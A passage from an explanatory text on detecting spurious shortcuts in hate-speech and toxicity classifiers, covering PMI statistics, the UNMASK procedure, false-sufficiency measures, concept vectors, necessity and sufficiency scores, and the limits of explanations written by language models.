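Here $p(t,c)$ is the share of posts that have both the word and the label, $p(t)$ is the share with the word, and $p(c)$ is the share with the label. PMI is 0 when the word and label are unrelated, and it rises by 1 each time the ratio doubles. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues examined, "gay" was six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, so the ratio is 6 and the PMI is about 2.6.

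In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) applied a reweighted version of PMI to four English datasets, from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront. Raw scores aren't comparable across datasets. A word that occurs only in hateful posts has a PMI of $\log_2(1/p(c))$, where $p(c)$ is the share of posts that are hateful. This is 4.2 in the Twitter dataset, where 5% of posts are hateful, and 3.1 in the Stormfront dataset, where 11% are. Ramponi and Tonelli therefore rescaled the scores before averaging them across platforms.

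The study used datasets whose builders hadn't searched for hateful keywords or users, but neutral words still ranked high. The top ten for Twitter included "RT", which marks a retweet, and "trump". Averaging across platforms moved "RT" out of the top ten but left "people" and "women" in it. Two annotators then sorted the 200 highest-ranking words and word fragments into four kinds.

| | Related to a minority identity | Unrelated to identity |
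|---|---|---|
| Authentic: expected to help identify hate speech | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | "kill", "stupid", "disgusting" |
| Spurious: not expected to help | "muslim", "women", "gay" | "people", "country", "RT" |

Both kinds of spurious term cause errors. A classifier wrongly flagged both "what have jews done to you?" and a retweet that said only "I'm mad at this". The two kinds need different repairs, however. Masking the spurious identity terms made classifiers fairer to the groups concerned on other platforms, but somewhat worse at recognising hate speech there.

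This sorting shows whether a word is relevant to the label, but not whether the word alone justifies it. "Disgusting" counts as authentic, for example, although people also use it to denounce insults.

PMI also can't show whether the labels are right. In the invented example of 1,000 posts, 100 attacks and 5 denunciations combine a group's name with a negative word. If the labels are correct, the PMI between this combination and the prohibited label is $\log_2(1/0.105)$, or 3.25. If annotators wrongly mark three of the denunciations as prohibited, the PMI is still 3.25, because every prohibited post still contains the combination. Someone has to read the five denunciations to find out whether the guidelines failed.

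Counts of single words miss longer patterns. Zhang and colleagues had software infer a grammar from each of their nine datasets and found phrases such as "The wall is", from posts about the US border wall, that often occurred in hateful posts. To decide whether such a pattern is a shortcut, they calculate its relative spuriousness:

$$\text{RS} = D_{\text{local}} - D_{\text{global}}$$

$D_{\text{local}}$ is how much the pattern changes the predicted probability of the label in a classifier trained on that one dataset. $D_{\text{global}}$ is the average change over classifiers trained on each of the nine datasets. If a phrase adds 0.40 to the probability in the first case and 0.05 in the second, its relative spuriousness is 0.35. A shortcut that exists in every dataset would score low, because all the classifiers would use it. Zhang and colleagues treat identity words, which were common to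 most datasets, as a separate problem.

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) looks for the training examples that influenced a classifier's wrong predictions and for the words in those examples that mattered most. For misclassified tweets in Davidson's dataset, the top items other than known hate terms included "white", "trash", "you" and the exclamation mark.

### Testing whether the classifier uses a pattern

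A classifier doesn't necessarily use every correlation in its training data. The correlated feature may be too rare to learn, or another feature may predict the label better. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a largely automated procedure that looks for candidate shortcuts in the data and then tests whether a classifier relies on them.

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't decide the label. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
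2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the software merges near-duplicates.
3. The software runs the patterns on 5,000 labelled texts. It keeps those that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
4. The researchers look at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. A classifier that relies on the pattern should wrongly give these texts the associated label unusually often.
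5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms the removal and Qwen checks the label. A pattern passes if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The researchers first tried this on MNLI, a dataset in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had identified some of its shortcuts. UNMASK selected ten patterns, and BERT relied on nine of them. For instance, removing an overlap of more than two words between the sentences lowered the probability BERT assigned to "implies" by 15 points.

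RoBERTa relied on only six patterns. For three other patterns that BERT used, the same edits changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points. Both models learned from the same data, so no statistic calculated from the data alone could have revealed this difference.

Ravuru and Srivastava also emphasise the pattern with the strongest association of the ten, although neither model was shown to use it. In this pattern, the first sentence contains a word such as "always" and the second a word such as "never". Of these pairs, 83% were contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs, which gives a PMI of 1.3. The test is weak evidence that the models ignored the pattern, because it had only 27 edited pairs. The estimated fall for BERT was 7.4 points, almost the same as the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed the test with 421 pairs.

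GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns in CivilComments, a dataset of news-site comments labelled for toxicity. Checking and merging left 223, and the researchers kept the ten with the highest scores. Seven concerned religion, race, sexual orientation or issues such as racism. The other three were frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten. The effect of "you" was about 40 points, which resembles the bias that Yue and Vance found in language models.

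These effects are upper limits because GPT-4o removed all the listed patterns in a comment at once. When it removed only one pattern, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

Whether insults count as a shortcut depends on the rule. GPT-4o receives a definition of the task and instructions to find patterns that aren't logically necessary for it, so a vague definition leaves it up to GPT-4o whether insults qualify. Calling someone an idiot is plainly relevant to toxicity, and removing insults had the largest effect, 67 points for BERT. The edited comments were supposed to stay toxic. If they did, the classifier was bad at recognising toxicity without explicit insults. One person reviewed 50 of the edited comments and judged that 49 had kept their correct label.

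Researchers can also use the patterns to repair a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava built balanced sets of comments with and without each pattern and retrained BERT's final layer. They then measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about eight groups.

| Source of the patterns | Lowest accuracy in any of the 16 categories |
|---|---|
| No repair | 59.0% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% |
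| GPT-4o's proposals without the statistical tests | 65.1% |
| PMI words that passed the statistical tests | 68.2% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% |

Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. The ten PMI words were all insults, so they covered none of the eight groups. The second and third rows varied by several points between training runs, so their order means little. Another repair method gave less encouraging results. For all eight groups, it was more accurate on harmless comments with UNMASK's patterns than with the simpler lists, but less accurate on toxic comments.

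UNMASK can find only patterns that a line of code can detect, such as a group's name next to a negative word. It can't detect irony or the intention behind a quotation.

### When a relevant feature counts as enough

A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can test for it directly. Nejadgholi and colleagues suspected false sufficiency in their three classifiers, which flagged most denunciations of insults as well as most insults. They wanted to measure which classifier was worst.

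The three classifiers are all versions of RoBERTa trained under general definitions of harmful language, two for toxicity and one for offensiveness. The Jigsaw classifier was trained on almost two million comments from Wikipedia and news sites. The Civil Comments classifier was trained on the news comments and was also trained to treat groups equally. The TweetEval classifier was trained on about 12,000 tweets. Because their training differed in these other ways, comparing the classifiers can't isolate the effect of their definitions.

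The test set contained 140 insults and 140 denunciations from HateCheck. For every possible threshold between 0 and 1, the researchers calculated the classifier's accuracy. Their measure subtracts the area under the resulting curve from 1:

$$\text{False\_Suff} = 1 - \int_0^1 \text{accuracy}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The result was 0.41 for Civil Comments, 0.40 for Jigsaw and 0.50 for TweetEval.

A value of 0.50 is chance level because the set is balanced. If a classifier scores both kinds of sentence alike, a threshold that catches 90% of the insults also wrongly flags 90% of the denunciations. Accuracy is then the average of 90% and 10%, or 50%, and the same happens at every other threshold. More generally, the area under the curve depends only on the average scores, so the measure equals

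$$\text{False\_Suff} = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\left(\bar{s}_{\text{insults}} - \bar{s}_{\text{denunciations}}\right)$$

TweetEval therefore gave insults and denunciations practically the same average score. Even Jigsaw, the best of the three, scored insults only about 0.20 higher.

This version of the formula also shows a weakness in the measure. A classifier that scored every insult 0.95 and every denunciation 0.75 would have a False_Suff of 0.40, even though a threshold of 0.8 would separate them perfectly. Nejadgholi and colleagues accept this because finding the right threshold requires labelled data, and they want classifiers that work over a wide range of thresholds. A classifier that scored everything 0 would also get 0.50, even though it wouldn't be treating negative emotion as sufficient. The measure is therefore informative only when combined with the finding that these classifiers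 flagged most of the sentences.

### Concept vectors

A developer may not have a test set like this. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore used a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to try to get the same ranking from the classifiers' internals.

RoBERTa converts a text $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$, from which a final step $h$ calculates the abuse score. The researchers generated several hundred sentences of the form "[protected group] are [negative emotion word]" to represent a concept, and collected random tweets for comparison. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to separate the two sets using $f(x)$. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points towards the concept.

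The next step is to nudge the representation of an ordinary tweet in this direction. The directional derivative gives the rate at which the abuse score changes:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Nejadgholi and colleagues calculated this derivative for 2,000 tweets and summarised the results in two scores. The direction score is the share of tweets with a positive derivative. The magnitude score is the sum of the positive derivatives divided by the total number of tweets. If four tweets had derivatives of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, the direction score would be 0.75 and the magnitude score 0.125. They repeated the procedure with many samples and compared the results with those from vectors for random sets of tweets.

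| Classifier | False_Suff | Direction | Magnitude | Magnitude, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

In both Jigsaw and TweetEval, the concept raised the abuse score for every tweet, so the direction score doesn't distinguish them. TweetEval is the worst by the magnitude score.

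It works less well with the other two classifiers. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote sentences about groups such as doctors, teachers and football players, using words for four emotions.

| Emotion | False_Suff: Civil / Jigsaw / TweetEval | Magnitude: Civil / Jigsaw / TweetEval |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 / 0.08 / 0.36 | 0.05 / 0.08 / 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 / 0.28 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.17 |
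| Sadness | 0.19 / 0.14 / 0.35 | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 / 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.13 |

TweetEval is again the worst on both measures, though only barely on False_Suff for anger. For every emotion, however, False_Suff is higher for Civil Comments than for Jigsaw, while the magnitude score is higher for Jigsaw. The conclusion that the two methods agree is therefore correct only about which classifier is worst.

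The lower False_Suff values in this experiment don't necessarily mean that the classifiers made better use of context. The abusive and harmless sentences often contained different emotion words, such as "trash" and "vindictive", so a classifier could partly separate them by those words alone. In the HateCheck sentences, the same kinds of insult appeared in both classes.

### What a concept vector contains

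TCAV assumes that the vector represents the intended concept. Researchers often check this by measuring how accurately the probe recognises the concept in new examples. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that a probe can pass this check by relying on a shortcut instead of the intended concept.

Researchers studied 148 concepts, such as horses and cars, in ResNet50, an image classifier. They first trained an ordinary probe for each concept and collected images without the concept that the probe mistook for it. A horse probe might, for example, pick out pastures without horses. They then trained a second probe to recognise these misclassified images, using no examples of the concept. On new images, the ordinary probes recognised the concept with an average accuracy of 81% and the second probes with 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

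The vectors were also alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44. When the researchers replaced the images' backgrounds with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell to about 55%. This drop suggests that the probes depended heavily on the surroundings, though some of it may come from the artificial look of the edited images.

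The vectors still carried some information about the concept. Moving images towards "dog" raised the scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. A concept vector can thus contain both the concept and things that usually appear with it, and a TCAV score doesn't show which of them affected the classifier.

This problem could well affect the results on negative emotion, although Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested only an image model. Nejadgholi and colleagues' concept sentences are all short, follow one template and name a protected group, while the comparison texts are ordinary tweets. A probe could separate them by length, sentence structure or the group's name without representing emotion. Comparing the vector with random ones doesn't rule this out. The second experiment used "They are [emotion word]", which removes the group but keeps the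 template. Sentences such as "[protected group] are [neutral word]" would make a better comparison, because only the emotion would differ.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

Even a reliable measure of how much a word affects a classifier's decision does not show how the word affects it. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each word in a flagged text two scores. Necessity is roughly how often the flag disappears when the word is replaced, and sufficiency is how often the flag remains when the word stays and other words are replaced.

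The rule determines how necessary and how sufficient a word should be for a classifier to flag a sentence. If hate speech requires a protected target, "women" should be necessary for flagging "I hate women", since "I hate oranges" is allowed. The word shouldn't be sufficient, since most sentences about women are harmless. Under a rule against abuse of any kind, the target should be less necessary.

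To calculate the scores, the researchers blank out different combinations of words and have a language model fill the gaps. They trained this model only on harmless posts so that it wouldn't add new hate speech. Each word takes part in about 100 such edits. To calculate necessity, they weight an edit that changes $k$ words by $1/k$, because any of those changes could have removed the flag.

They applied this to a classifier trained on the hate speech label in Founta's dataset, using the sentence "These women disgust me so much" and the same sentence about Muslims.

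| Word | Necessity, women | Sufficiency, women | Necessity, Muslims | Sufficiency, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the group | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "disgust" | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The classifier labeled both sentences correctly, but only the one about women for an acceptable reason. It usually flagged that sentence only when both the group and the disgust were present, as the rule requires. It flagged the other sentence whatever words surrounded "Muslims", and replacing "disgust" removed the flag only about a fifth of the time.

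Differences in the sufficiency of group names predict errors on other sentences. On each of three datasets, Balkır and colleagues trained one classifier with the hate speech label and another with a broader label for abuse. For each group, they compared the average sufficiency of its name in hateful HateCheck sentences with the share of neutral or positive statements about the group that the classifier flagged.

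| Training labels | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless statements flagged, women | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless statements flagged, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

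The pairs of rows also show the effect of requiring a protected target, which excludes insults without one from the label. In five of six comparisons, the group's name was more necessary in the classifier trained on hate speech than in the one trained on abuse, so the classifiers had learned something about this requirement. But narrowing the label doesn't add harmless posts about Muslims to the training data. The narrower label made almost no difference to the sufficiency of "Muslims" in the Founta and Vidgen classifiers, and in the Davidson classifiers the name was much more sufficient with the narrower label.

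Balkır and colleagues compared their scores with SHAP, the method Hartmann and colleagues used in their audit. SHAP gives each word a single number, and the average for "Muslims" was almost the same in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, at 0.39 and 0.37. Yet the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless statements about Muslims, while the Davidson classifier flagged 22%. The sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, reflected this difference. The comparison covers only six classifiers and two groups, and the language model's replacements varied in quality.

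The distinction also helps interpret UNMASK, whose editing step measures something close to necessity. Suppose a classifier flags every post that contains "Muslims" and every post that contains "disgust". It would still flag "These Muslims disgust me" if only one of those words were removed, so both words would seem unimportant even though each is sufficient to trigger a flag. UNMASK partly avoids this problem by removing all the listed patterns together.

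The same problem may explain another of its results. On film reviews, words such as "superb" predicted the label well, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than 1 point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that BERT didn't rely on these words. But the edited reviews still had to be positive, so they contained other signs of approval that BERT could use.

### Explanations that a language model writes

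A language model can also explain its label in words. The explanation may name the clause the model applied, the group it treated as the target, or an exception it missed. Moderators can use it to find ambiguous wording in a rule.

The reason a model gives for a label may not have influenced it. A model that flags every mention of Muslims could still cite the word "disgust" in its explanation, because that is the reason given in the rule. An explanation that omits the group's name is no evidence that the name had no influence. Reasoning written before the label can affect it, but may still leave out something else that did.

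Language models also make mistakes about what a text contains. Ravuru and Srivastava asked Qwen3-32B whether texts matched simple patterns and compared its answers with the results of code that checked the same patterns. The two agreed 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time when a pattern combined several conditions or included a negation. For those patterns, the figures for two versions of Gemini were 71% and 58%.

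A model's explanation is more useful as a testable prediction. If a model says it flagged a post because of an insult, replacing the insult with neutral words should remove the flag. If it says immigrants aren't on the list of protected groups, as Hy4 did in Wang and Song's study, adding them to the list should change its label for attacks on immigrants but not for harmless posts about them.
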